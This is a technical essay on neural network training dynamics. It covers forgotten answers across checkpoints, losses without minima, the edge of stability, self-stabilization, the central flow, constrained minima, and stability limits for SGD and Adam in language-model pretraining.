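Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, looked at language models' answers to individual problems. They trained Qwen2.5 models further on 4,000 problems, either by reinforcement learning or on worked solutions, and saved eight checkpoints from each run. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-weight model solved 39.7% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. For 58.7% of the problems, at least one of its checkpoints had found the right answer, so the final model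 failed on 19% of all the problems even though an earlier checkpoint had solved them.

Chance accounts for some of these losses. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, a model that guessed among four options at eight checkpoints would be right at least once on 90% of the questions. Li and colleagues got a firmer result by drawing 64 answers per problem, either all from the last checkpoint or spread over all eight. Spreading them raised the share of problems solved at least once by more than 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. If every checkpoint had the same chance of solving each problem, spreading the answers would make no difference. But the runs were short, so the changes may reflect continued learning rather than oscillation around a plateau.

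### Losses with no minimum to reach

In some problems no finite setting of the weights is a minimum, so arrival is impossible however long training lasts. The best-known case is a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the −log p loss, on separable data, meaning that some weights classify every training example correctly. With one weight w and one example, the loss can be

log(1 + e^(−w))

The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−w)) is 0.31 at w = 1 and 0.00005 at w = 10, and it never reaches zero. With step size 1, gradient descent from w = 0 reaches about 6.9 after a thousand steps and about 13.8 after a million. The loss and the gradient approach zero and the predicted class stops changing early, but the weight grows without bound.

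If a network classifies every training example correctly and its last layer can be scaled up, multiplying its outputs by a number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy loss, so the network can't be at a minimum. Daniel Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that when a linear classifier is trained on classes it can separate, its weight vector grows without limit, but the vector's direction converges to that of the separator with the widest margin between the classes. An explanation by optimum still applies to the direction, which is the optimum of a different problem, maximizing the margin. Large steps don't necessarily stop the loss from falling. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) proves, for a class of two-layer networks, that SGD becomes more likely to remain stable as the loss falls.

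Weight decay would stop this growth, but it can also remove minima. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through them, so multiplying certain weights ζ by any positive number leaves the network's output unchanged. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, prove that the loss plus weight decay then has no stationary point unless ζ = 0. Scaling ζ doesn't change the data loss, so the gradient of that loss has no component along ζ. The gradient of the penalty points along ζ, so the two can't cancel.

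Practical networks add a small constant ε to the normalization to avoid dividing by zero. This restores stationary points, but Ahn and colleagues estimate their sharpness at around 1/ε, which is very large. They also prove that, under mild conditions, gradient descent from almost any starting point cannot converge to a stationary point whose sharpness exceeds 2/η.

Scale invariance also complicates the measurements on ResNet-101, which has normalization layers. Halving the weights ζ doubles the gradient with respect to ζ without changing the function the network computes. The gradient's length therefore depends on the size of the weights as well as on how much there is left to learn, and two runs with different step sizes may differ in both.

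A minimum at infinity can also look like an ordinary one. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found long channels in which the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly. Along a channel, two neurons develop nearly identical input weights while their output weights grow towards plus and minus infinity. For example, neurons with input weights 1.01 and 0.99 and output weights 50 and −50 together compute

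50σ(1.01x) − 50σ(0.99x) ≈ xσ′(x)

where σ is the activation function and σ′ its derivative. The pair approximates a function that neither neuron could compute alone, and the approximation improves as the input weights come closer and the output weights grow.

Let ε now be half the distance between the two neurons' input weights. As the neurons approach each other, the slope along the channel falls in proportion to ε³, while the sharpness across it rises in proportion to 1/ε². With a fixed step size η, the run therefore stalls when the sharpness reaches 2/η, at a point that Martinelli and colleagues note looks like a flat minimum. They found such channels with substantial probability in small networks on every regression task they tried, but have not measured how often they occur in large models. A stalled network already computes roughly what it would compute at the end of the channel, so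 it can be near the minimum in function even though its weights are infinitely far from it.

### A distribution in place of the optimum

When the weights never stop changing, Zhang and colleagues propose looking for convergence in the distribution of the weights over time. An invariant measure, or stationary distribution, is a probability distribution over weight settings that an update leaves unchanged. In the run with step size 1.1, it gives probability one half to each of the two points, and an update swaps the points without changing these probabilities. Convergence to a minimum is the special case in which a single point has all the probability.

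The main theorem covers networks trained by SGD with cross-entropy and weight decay. If the initial weights are small enough and the step size isn't too large, weight decay keeps the weights in a bounded region, and the average change in training loss per step over n steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With full-batch gradient descent, the changes add up to the first loss minus the last, so their average is at most a fixed number divided by n. The random choice of mini-batches slows this to 1/√n. A second theorem covers networks with batch normalization.

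This explains how a loss can level off without a vanishing gradient, but the argument would work for almost any bounded quantity. It doesn't show how low the loss is or that the running averages approach a limit. Zhang and colleagues cite Jean-Christophe Yoccoz's example of a continuous map on a bounded region whose running averages never settle. In general, they can prove only that the distribution repeatedly comes close to some invariant measure. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) gives partial results on convergence, with one method that requires adding random noise to every step.

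Even so, a distribution can support explanations. In the photograph classifier with a cat bias, the average probability for "cat" equals the share of cats in the training set when the slope of the loss with respect to that bias is zero. The slope is rarely zero in a full-batch run that oscillates, but its average over T steps equals, in magnitude, the total change in the bias divided by ηT. If the bias changes by at most 1 over 10,000 steps of size 0.1, the average slope is at most 0.001 in magnitude. The probability of "cat", averaged over all the checkpoints, then matches the share of cats to within 0.001, although a single checkpoint may miss by more.

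This works because the property is a slope of the loss. In the two-weight cycle, the gradients at the two points also average to zero, but the average output is still 0.95x rather than x. Anyone carrying over a result about minima has to check whether the property it concerns is a slope of the loss.

Chandramoorthy and colleagues use long-run averages to study generalization, which is how well a network does on new data. They call a training algorithm statistically stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the long-run average loss on any input, and they prove that such an algorithm has similar average losses on training data and new data. Their proof assumes that these averages don't depend on the initial weights. To support this assumption, they trained four copies of VGG16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. The copies reached different weights,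 but their test accuracies settled into similar ranges.

The assumption goes beyond this evidence because it has to hold for every input. It fails for the network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trained only on (1, 1). Gradient descent never changes w₁ − w₂, so the output on (1, 0) depends on the initial weights however long training continues. Networks with similar accuracies can also give different answers to individual questions.

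In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) bound the worst gap between training loss and expected loss anywhere on the attractor, the set of weights over which an optimizer keeps moving in the long run. The bound grows with the "sharpness dimension", roughly the number of directions that can stretch before contraction in the others outweighs the stretching. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, from scratch on a small Wikipedia dataset with many combinations of settings. The sharpness dimension tended to be higher where the gap was larger. Under the widely used optimizer AdamW, ordinary sharpness had a strong tendency to be lower where the gap was larger.

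The correlations are more persuasive than the bound. The theorem assumes a bounded loss, but cross-entropy has no upper limit. The dimension can also greatly overstate the size of the attractor because it uses the worst stretching at any point. The two-weight cycle consists of two points, so its true dimension is zero, but the formula gives 2, the dimension of the whole weight space.

A distribution also doesn't determine which network engineers get, since they deploy one setting of the weights and not an average. A run that stops on the cycle returns 0.66x or 1.25x, depending on whether it took an even or odd number of steps. Engineers often avoid this by reducing the step size at the end. Zhang and colleagues prove that one sufficiently small step lowers the expected loss if it starts from a stationary distribution that isn't confined to stationary points. In the example, one step of size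 0.1 from the cycle reduces the average loss from 0.043 to 0.030, and further small steps lead to (1, 1).

The weights at that minimum are equal even if they started unequal, because the large steps removed the difference before the small ones began. Small steps alone would have led to a different point on the curve ab = 1, so explaining why the weights are equal requires including the phase of training in which the run did not converge.

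## Why gradient descent oscillates at the edge of stability

The run with step size 1.1 never settled because its steps were too large for every minimum on the curve ab = 1. How large a step can be depends on the curvature of the loss, and a loss with a single weight x is enough to show why:

L(x) = ½Sx²

S is the curvature, and so also the sharpness. The gradient is Sx, so each update changes x, the weight's displacement from the minimum, to x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x. If S is below 1/η, the factor 1 − ηS lies between 0 and 1, and the weight approaches the minimum from one side. If S lies between 1/η and 2/η, the factor is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the weight jumps over the minimum at every step and lands closer to it. If S is above 2/η, the weight still jumps over the minimum but lands farther away each time.

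With η = 0.01, the limit 2/η is 200. At a sharpness of 190, each step multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by −0.9, so after ten steps the distance is about a third of what it was. At a sharpness of 210, the factor is −1.1, so in ten steps the distance grows about 2.6-fold and the loss almost sevenfold.

With many weights, the quadratic approximation to the loss behaves like a set of such valleys, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian, each with its own factor. A single eigenvalue above 2/η makes the oscillation grow, even if the run converges in every other direction.

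On the curve ab = 1 the sharpness is a² + b², so gradient descent can settle at a minimum there only if a² + b² is below 2/η.

| Step size η | Limit 2/η | Positive minima that can hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | those with a between 0.22 and 4.47 |
| 0.4 | 5 | those with a between 0.46 and 2.19 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | those with a between 0.71 and 1.41 |
| 1.1 | 1.82 | none |

Once η exceeds 1, no minimum is stable, and the weights settle into the two-point cycle instead. For equal weights, *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) shows that this cycle attracts nearby runs until η reaches √5 − 1, about 1.24, where the cycle becomes unstable and its period doubles.

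### Sharpness in real networks

If a real network behaved like the quadratic, a run would diverge soon after its sharpness passed 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tested this by training a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent. With a step size of 1/300, where the limit is 600, the sharpness dipped briefly and then rose for the rest of the run, a tendency they call progressive sharpening. It was still below the limit when the network classified 99% of the images correctly. In a larger image classifier, trained with steps so small that they approximate continuous motion, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228.

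They then trained the small network with η = 0.01. When the sharpness reached 200, the weights at first oscillated along the most curved direction with growing swings, as the quadratic predicts. These swings were too small to affect the loss until about 215 steps later, when the loss spiked. But the run didn't diverge. The loss went back to falling, with frequent jumps, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Runs with other step sizes did the same, each at its own value of 2/η.

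Smaller steps would avoid the oscillation, but training would take more of them. With cross-entropy loss, a run with a step size small enough to keep it stable needed 3,700 steps, while an unstable run with a larger step size needed 1,000.

In another experiment, they trained with η = 2/200 for 6,000 steps and then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new limit of 300. So it had stayed at 200 only because of the step size. If the run had simply reached a region of constant sharpness, cutting the step size wouldn't have made the sharpness rise.

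Progressive sharpening is weaker in very wide networks, in shallow ones and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually falls at the end of training because the loss flattens as the network becomes confident of its correct answers. Cohen, Kaur and their co-authors did not know why the sharpness rises.

An exact identity does limit where the curvature can go once the weights keep moving. Let d be the change in the weights at one step and r a weighted average of the curvature along that step. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* derives the change in the loss as

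L(after) − L(before) = −½‖d‖²(2/η − r)

The loss falls if r is below 2/η and rises if r is above it. Adding up all the steps of a run gives

average of r = 2/η − 2 × (total fall in loss) / (sum of all ‖d‖²)

where longer steps count for more in the average. The loss can fall only by a finite amount, so if the steps don't shrink away, the average must approach 2/η. The two-point cycle with η = 1.1 obeys this exactly. The sharpness is 0.99 at one of its points and 2.74 at the other, but the curvature averaged along the line between them is 1.82, which is 2/1.1.

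The paper presents this identity as the reason that the curvature reaches 2/η from any starting point, but the identity only establishes what must hold if the weights keep moving. It doesn't explain why they keep moving. When a run settles at a minimum, the sum of squared steps stays finite and the curvature can remain anywhere below 2/η, as in the run from (2, 1) with step size 0.1.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

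The two-weight loss shows why a run can survive a sharpness above its limit. Write e for the error ab − 1. One update multiplies the difference a² − b² by exactly

1 − η²e²

This factor is below 1 whether e is positive or negative, as long as the error isn't too large. So an oscillating error keeps making the weights more equal, and minima with more equal weights are flatter.

Suppose training starts at (2.5, 0.404) with η = 0.4, next to a minimum whose sharpness of 6.4 is above the limit of 5. The error starts at 0.01, and each step at first multiplies it by about −1.56. After twelve steps the loss has risen from 0.00005 to 0.63, and a² − b² has dropped from 6.1 to 4.1. Within a few more steps the weights reach a region flat enough for the error to shrink, and they settle at about (1.71, 0.58), where the sharpness is 3.3.

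The same thing happens in any smooth loss. Imagine the weights at a distance x from the floor of a valley, along its most curved direction u, while the floor is at w̄. The loss there is higher than on the floor by about ½Sx². If S varies along the valley, then moving to a place where S is smaller lowers the loss, and it does so on both walls, since x² doesn't depend on the sign of x. A Taylor expansion of the gradient contains this effect:

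∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The term xSu makes the weights jump across the valley and changes sign at every jump. The last term, which comes from the third derivatives of the loss, always has the same sign, so each update includes a small step in a direction that reduces the sharpness. Theories based on a quadratic approximation leave this term out.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, turned this into a pair of equations. Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Let α = −∇L·∇S, which measures how fast gradient descent would raise the sharpness without any oscillation, and let β = ‖∇S‖². Then, approximately,

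xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²)

The first equation is the quadratic rule again, with S = 2/η + y. A cycle starts with x near zero, when the sharpness rises by ηα at each step under the second equation. Once y is positive, x starts to grow, slowly and then exponentially. When x² passes 2α/β, the bracket turns negative and the sharpness begins to fall. But x keeps growing until y is back at zero, so the sharpness drops well below the limit before the oscillation dies away. Then the sharpness rises again. After a change of variables, this is the predator-prey model that ecologists use for foxes and rabbits, where the size of the oscillation corresponds to the number of foxes.

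In the two-weight run the sharpness fell once and stayed low, because ∇L, and therefore α, is zero at a minimum with zero loss. In a real network at the edge of stability there is still loss to reduce, and reducing it tends to increase the sharpness.

In the simplified equations, the cycles never die out. In experiments by Damian and his co-authors on small image and text classifiers, the cycles shrank after a few rounds to a steady oscillation with x² near 2α/β. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, found in a small example with two weights that whether the cycles shrink or grow depends on how lopsided the valley is in cross-section. In neural networks, the cycles always seem to shrink when only one direction is unstable, but why network losses have the shape that causes this is an open question.

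Damian and colleagues also proved that the equations track gradient descent closely, under conditions that they checked on their networks. One condition is that α is positive, so the theorem assumes progressive sharpening rather than explaining it. Another is that only one eigenvalue is near the limit, but in practice several usually reach it, one after another. The theorem also covers only a limited number of steps, not a whole run.

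### The central flow

The exact oscillation is hard to follow, particularly with several unstable directions. Cohen, Damian and colleagues instead derived an equation for the time-averaged path, which they call a central flow. For one unstable direction the derivation is short. Write the weights as

wₜ = w̄ₜ + xₜu

where w̄ is the average over a stretch of steps, so that x averages to zero. Let σ² be the average of x², the variance of the oscillation. Averaging the expansion of the gradient removes the term xSu and leaves

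dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where w now stands for the averaged weights and one unit of time corresponds to one step. Without the second term this is gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent approximates when its steps are tiny.

The variance σ² is still unknown. To find it, they use the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. By the chain rule, the sharpness along the path changes at the rate

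dS/dt = −η∇S·∇L − ½ησ²‖∇S‖²

The first term is progressive sharpening and the second is the effect of the oscillation. They cancel only if

σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖²

This equals 2α/β, the steady value of x² in the equations for the cycle. Putting it back into the flow gives

dw/dt = −η(∇L − ((∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖²)∇S)

which is the loss gradient with its component along ∇S removed. For example, if −∇L is (3, 4) and ∇S is (2, 0), then σ² is 3 and the averaged weights move in the direction (0, 4). The loss still falls, but at a rate of 16η instead of 25η. If gradient flow would lower the sharpness anyway, the formula for σ² gives a negative number, which no variance can be. The oscillation then dies out, and the path follows ordinary gradient flow until the sharpness reaches the limit again.

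When several directions are unstable, a covariance matrix replaces σ². Three requirements determine it: no eigenvalue of the Hessian may rise above 2/η, the weights oscillate only in directions whose eigenvalue equals 2/η, and no variance is negative.

The loss never rises along the central flow, although it jumps about along the actual run. The jumps come from the height of the valley walls. At a distance x from the floor the loss is higher by ½(2/η)x², or x²/η, so the smoothed training loss is roughly

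L(w̄) + σ²/η

This separates two reasons for a high training loss. One is that the averaged weights still fit the data badly. The other is oscillation, and reducing the step size removes much of the loss it causes.

### How closely it follows real runs

Cohen, Damian and their co-authors tested the central flow on several kinds of network, including a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it on part of CIFAR-10 with squared loss and step size 0.01. Its sharpness reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached it at about step 3,600. The real weights stayed close to the central flow throughout, but moved further and further from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the variance of the oscillation in each direction, even with three unstable directions at once, when the individual swings look erratic. This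 is the best evidence for the approach, because σ² is calculated from the gradients of the loss and the sharpness, not fitted to the size of the oscillation.

The flow fits less well as the step size gets large. On some problems it slightly mispredicts the variance, and the errors add up over a long run. Large spikes in the loss can also make it inaccurate. Both problems seem more common with cross-entropy than with squared loss. All the runs used full-batch gradients, so they don't show what happens with mini-batches.

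The derivation also can't explain why the sharpness stays at 2/η, because it uses that observation to calculate σ². The feedback that Damian and his co-authors found explains why it stays there for one unstable direction.

Berthier partly justifies the flow. He assumes a loss g + εh, where g has a valley of minima, h tilts the valley and ε is small. As ε shrinks, the path of gradient descent approaches the gradient flow of h along the valley floor, confined to the part where the sharpness is at most 2/η. The motion has three timescales. For ε = 0.0001, the weights cross the valley at every step, the sharpness cycles over on the order of a hundred steps, and the drift along the valley takes on the order of ten thousand. His calculation also explains why the fluctuations stay large once a second eigenvalue reaches the limit. With one unstable direction, a steady oscillation exists, but with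 two or more, a single oscillation generally can't balance the sharpening in every direction.

Berthier describes his results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence, and he has to assume that the path stays within the stable part of the valley. That assumption fails in one of his examples. If nothing in the loss pushes the weights sideways off the valley floor, x shrinks to almost nothing while the run is stable. The sharpness then rises far past the limit before the oscillation grows large enough to have an effect, and once it does, the run diverges. He suspects that the central flow holds only if there is some small sideways disturbance. Real training has many such disturbances, and rounding errors may be enough.

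*Edge Flow* (2026) and rod flow average over only the jump from one wall to the other, so unlike the central flow they also describe the cycles of sharpness. Rod flow treats two successive settings of the weights as the ends of a rod. Berthier reports that both models are about as accurate as the central flow or slightly better, but that the cycles they predict often have the wrong size or timing. The central flow is simpler and nearly as good for explaining where a run goes over thousands of steps.

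### A minimum under a constraint

The central flow comes to rest when the loss gradient has no component left after the projection. Then

∇L = −½σ²∇S

so the two gradients lie along the same line and point in opposite directions. Any small move that lowers the loss would raise the sharpness. This is the usual condition for a minimum of the loss among the weights whose sharpness is at most 2/η, and ½σ² is its Lagrange multiplier, the number that measures how hard the constraint holds the solution back.

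A small change to the two-weight loss gives an example. Add a weak pull of the first weight towards 2:

L(a,b) = ½(ab − 1)² + 0.005(a − 2)²

The loss is now zero only at (2, 0.5), where the sharpness is about 4.25. Gradient descent can settle there with step size 0.4, where the limit is 5, but not with step size 0.8, where the limit is 2.5. With step size 0.8, the central flow moves along the valley towards (2, 0.5) but stops at about (1.42, 0.70). Gradient descent that starts near this point alternates between about (1.45, 0.77) and (1.39, 0.63), whose midpoint is again (1.42, 0.70). The formula gives σ² ≈ 0.0055, a swing of 0.074 to each side, which matches the alternation.

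Assuming that training ends at the minimum of this loss, a theorist would predict that the first weight is 2 and that the network returns its input. The predicted weight is off by almost 30%. The predicted output is nearly right on average, since the actual output alternates between 0.88x and 1.11x, with a mean of about 0.997x.

There is a good case that this rescues explanation by optimum. Optimality models have always come with constraints. Parker's model of dung flies had to take into account 156 minutes of searching and guarding, and nobody thinks this made it any less an explanation by optimum. Here the constraint is that the sharpness can't exceed 2/η. The amended explanation also makes predictions that the original couldn't, such as a sharpness of 200 for a step size of 0.01 and a renewed rise in sharpness after the step size is cut.

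Its defenders can also argue that the oscillation doesn't matter for most of what people want to know. Cohen, Damian and their co-authors suggest regarding the central flow as the "true" training process, and the actual run as a noisy way to compute it that takes less computation. They also find that the network's outputs along the central flow closely approximate its average outputs along the real run. If so, theorists can ignore the oscillation, as physicists ignore the motion of single molecules when they calculate the pressure of a gas.

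The opposing argument is that the limit 2/η comes from the algorithm that does the minimizing, whereas Parker's 156 minutes are a fact about flies and their surroundings. Changing the algorithm changes the limit even when the loss and the step size stay the same. Cohen, Kaur and their co-authors also trained with momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. (This β is unrelated to ‖∇S‖².) The limit is then (2 + 2β)/η for the standard form and (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) for a variant due to Yurii Nesterov. With a step size of 0.01 and β = 0.9, these limits are 380 and about 136, compared with 200 without momentum. In their experiments the sharpness rose to the limit for each algorithm and leveled off there. So one loss has three different constrained minima, and the loss alone doesn't determine which one applies.

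The oscillation changes the path of the weights, since gradient flow from the same starting weights follows a different one. The term ½σ²∇S exists only because the weights oscillate across the valley floor instead of settling on it, so an explanation that cites the constrained minimum already includes the effect of not being at a minimum.

One could try to put the step size into the function being optimized. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive both flows from a function of two successive settings of the weights:

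A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

The gradient of A is zero exactly where gradient descent either stays at one point or alternates between two. A also yields the central flow if σ² is treated as a Lagrange multiplier. But a stable cycle is not a minimum of A. In the simplest case, where the Hessian is the same at both ends, the cycle minimizes A with respect to the midpoint and maximizes it with respect to the distance between the ends. The explanation also still depends on η, which is part of the definition of A.

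On balance, the opposing case is stronger against explanations that cite only the loss, because they can't account for where a run at the edge of stability goes. Whether an explanation that cites both the loss and the algorithm can work depends on the property to be explained.

Equilibrium explanation works best for the sharpness itself. Gradient descent reaches a sharpness of 2/η from many starting points and returns to it after a disturbance, so that value is an equilibrium in Sober's sense, like the even sex ratio. The loss can keep falling at this equilibrium, as it did in the vision transformer long after the sharpness had reached its limit.

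For other properties, a theorist must again assume that the run reaches a minimum, in this case the constrained one. A run can be held at the limit without having reached the lowest loss that the limit allows. Damian and his co-authors say that their theorem isn't enough to prove that gradient descent converges to a stationary point of the constrained problem. A run that stops while its loss is still falling along the central flow hasn't reached such a point.

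Some results about minima need correcting even when training reaches the constrained minimum. The photograph classifier's match with the share of cats depends on the loss having zero slope with respect to the cat bias. At the constrained minimum, this slope is −½σ² times the slope of the sharpness with respect to the same bias, which needn't be zero. So a network built from the averaged weights would miss the share of cats by that amount, although the average over the oscillating run still matches it.

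The step size also changes during most real training runs, and the constraint changes with it. The earlier step size doesn't always affect where the weights end. In the two-weight loss with the pull towards 2, cutting the step size from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the limit to 5, and the weights can then drift to (2, 0.5), where they would have ended with the smaller step size throughout. Without the pull, the earlier step size can affect the endpoint. A run from (2.5, 0.404) with step size 0.1 ends at about (2.50, 0.40), but if it starts with step size 0.4 and switches to 0.1 after settling, it ends at (1.71, 0.58). Both endpoints have zero loss and a sharpness far below the final limit of 20, so the final constraint doesn't distinguish between them. The second network is flatter because its step size was once larger, which is an explanation by history.

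## Whether large models are trained at the edge of stability

The central flow closely matched the training runs it was tested on, but those runs used plain gradient descent on the whole training set. Language models are trained on mini-batches, with optimizers that rescale the step for each weight. Both changes move the stability limit, so a run can be at its limit while its sharpness is far from 2/η. Most training recipes also shrink the step size at the end, which could remove the oscillation before anyone uses the network.

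### Mini-batches

Suppose a network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on two examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), using half the squared loss. The average loss has curvature ½ in both directions, so full-batch gradient descent is stable for step sizes η up to 4. Each example affects only one weight, so SGD with one example per step multiplies that weight's error by 1 − η and is stable only up to η = 2. At that step size the sharpness is ½, which is half of 2/η, but any larger step makes SGD diverge.

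Averaging the two losses hides the curvature that each step meets. Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano proposed a measure in 2024 that avoids this. For a mini-batch with gradient g and Hessian H, it is the curvature of the batch's own loss along its own gradient,

gᵀHg / ‖g‖²

and batch sharpness is its average over mini-batches. In the example it is 1, exactly 2/η. As with full-batch steps, a mini-batch step raises the loss on its own batch when the curvature along it exceeds 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano found that batch sharpness hovers around 2/η in SGD runs, while ordinary sharpness stays lower. Most of their experiments used image classifiers of the ResNet type and plain SGD, according to Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*. Cai and her or his co-authors also object that the measure doesn't reduce to ordinary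 sharpness when the batch is the whole training set, since the gradient need not point in the most curved direction.

Another approach is to work out which settings make SGD diverge on a quadratic loss. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, use a theorem by Rotem Mulayoff and Tomer Michaeli that the average squared distance from the minimum stays bounded only if two conditions hold. The step size must be below 2 divided by the sharpness, as in full-batch training, and the ratio of step size to batch size must be below a limit that depends on how much the curvature varies between batches. A run with large batches reaches the limit on the step size first, while a run with small batches reaches the limit on the ratio first and can then diverge if the batch size is reduced further.

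Divergence in this sense does not always look like a growing oscillation. In an example from Meterez and colleagues, half the batches have curvature 1, half have curvature 3, and the step size is 1. Each step multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by either 0 or −2. The squared displacement, averaged over runs, doubles at every step, but a typical run soon draws a batch with curvature 1 and lands on the minimum.

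### Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, of its gradient, and v, of its squared gradient. Its step is ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant, so weights with small gradients take steps that are large relative to those gradients. Stability therefore depends on the preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of D^(−1/2)HD^(−1/2), where D is the diagonal matrix with entries √v + ε. For example, if a weight's gradients are typically 0.001, preconditioning turns a raw curvature of 5 along that weight into about 5,000.

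The running average m also raises the limit. Let x be the distance from the minimum along one direction, s the preconditioned curvature there, and β₁ the share of the old average that Adam keeps. With the gradients measured in the same rescaled units,

m_new = β₁m + (1 − β₁)sx

x_new = x − ηm_new

At the limit, x and m reverse sign at every step without changing size. Putting m = −m_new into the first equation gives m_new = sx(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁), and the second equation requires ηm_new = 2x. Therefore

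s = 2(1 + β₁) / (η(1 − β₁))

For the usual β₁ = 0.9, the stability threshold is 38/η. Gradients of opposite sign largely cancel in the average, so Adam can remain stable at 19 times as much curvature as it could with β₁ = 0.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues observed in 2022 that the preconditioned sharpness of full-batch Adam rises to this limit and stays near it. Fong and Yang's *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) traces this to v. When the preconditioned sharpness is above the limit, the weights overshoot, the gradients grow, and v grows with them, which lowers the preconditioned sharpness. When it is below the limit, the gradients and v shrink, which raises it again. This happens even when the loss is a parabola, whose curvature never changes.

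Adam can't be expected to stay at a minimum. As a weight approaches the minimum, its gradient shrinks and its steps become larger relative to the gradient, until it overshoots. On the parabola ½λx², Fong and Yang find an exact cycle in which x alternates between two opposite values, which are ±η/38 for any λ when β₁ = 0.9 and ε is negligible. They prove that on such a loss, if ε is small enough, the preconditioned curvature can't remain more than about half a percent below the stability limit forever.

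In real networks, they found that the preconditioned sharpness could stay well above the limit, especially with β₁ = 0, while the curvature along Adam's rescaled gradient stayed close to the limit. They also trained GPT-2 medium on the same 64 sequences at every step. Successive gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions for long stretches while the loss kept falling. But this setup is very different from normal pretraining.

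### Language models trained with Adam

Cai and colleagues tested ordinary training, with mini-batches of fresh text and AdamW, the common variant of Adam with weight decay. They examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs of models with 43 million to 787 million weights.

At each checkpoint they froze v and replaced the loss on each mini-batch with its quadratic approximation. They then ran the optimizer on these quadratics for 25 or 50 steps at various step sizes and recorded the smallest one at which the weights diverged. They counted the checkpoint as at the edge if this step size was within 10% of the one used in training. A quadratic with a negative eigenvalue has no minimum, so the optimizer diverges on it at any step size. To isolate the effect of the step size, they added a penalty just large enough to cancel the negative curvature.

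In a comparison of three models with 104, 344 and 787 million weights, 54 of the 90 checkpoints from runs with the three smallest peak step sizes were at the edge by the 10% criterion. At the three largest peak step sizes, only 12 of 90 were, mostly because the runs were beyond the edge. With the largest, the estimated limit was on average a tenth of the step size in use. Training didn't diverge there, but it ended with a higher loss.

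Batch size also affected how long training stayed at the edge of stability. The 43-million-weight model stayed there for most of the run with batches of 512 and 1,024 sequences, but left early with batches of 256. From step 3,600 of that last run onwards, none of the step sizes tested made the quadratic model diverge.

Meterez and colleagues dispute this last finding. They trained a model with 150 million weights, not counting the layers that convert tokens to and from vectors, on 3 billion tokens with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. They too ran the optimizer on a quadratic approximation with v frozen, but they varied the batch size along with the step size and ran each test on a tenth as much text as the original training used. The boundary between stable and unstable settings depended on the ratio of step size to batch size for batches of 1 and 64, as the theorem predicts for noise,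 but on the step size alone for batches of 1,024. In every case, halving the step size made the quadratic model stable.

| | Cai and colleagues | Meterez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a test run | 25 or 50 steps | 10% of the training text |
| Criterion for the edge | limit within 10% of the step size in use | limit within a factor of 2 |
| Small batches | not at the edge | at an edge set by noise |
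| Negative eigenvalues | usually below a tenth of the largest positive one | as large as the positive ones at batch size 64, larger at 1,024 |

Meterez and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short test runs. Fifty steps with 256 sequences cover about 13 million tokens, against 300 million in their own tests, and an instability caused by noise may take longer to appear. The objection is fair, and the October 2026 version of the study by Cai and colleagues still uses runs of this length. But part of the disagreement is about the criterion. A run that could raise its step size by 80% before diverging is at the edge by one standard but well inside it by the other. The longer tests are the better guide for small batches, but "within a factor of 2" is a much looser result than the full-batch runs gave, where the sharpness was almost exactly at its limit.

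The two groups agree that the Hessian has negative eigenvalues but differ on their size, and the rescaling by v may explain the difference. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is neurons that are almost never active. The v of such a neuron's weights is close to zero, and dividing by it inflates any curvature, positive or negative. Rare tokens have a similar effect, and Cai and colleagues had removed sequences that contain them. Rescaling by positive numbers can make a negative eigenvalue larger in magnitude, but it can't create one.

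Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) tracked the curvature of larger models during training in *Taming Curvature*. Estimating the largest eigenvalue normally takes many passes through the network. Because the corresponding eigenvector changes slowly, they started each estimate from the previous step's result and needed only about five Hessian-vector products. They used AdamW to train models with 8, 16 and 32 layers, the largest with 3 billion weights. The preconditioned sharpness of the two deeper models spiked while the step size was still rising, and both runs diverged. The 8-layer model had lower curvature and trained smoothly.

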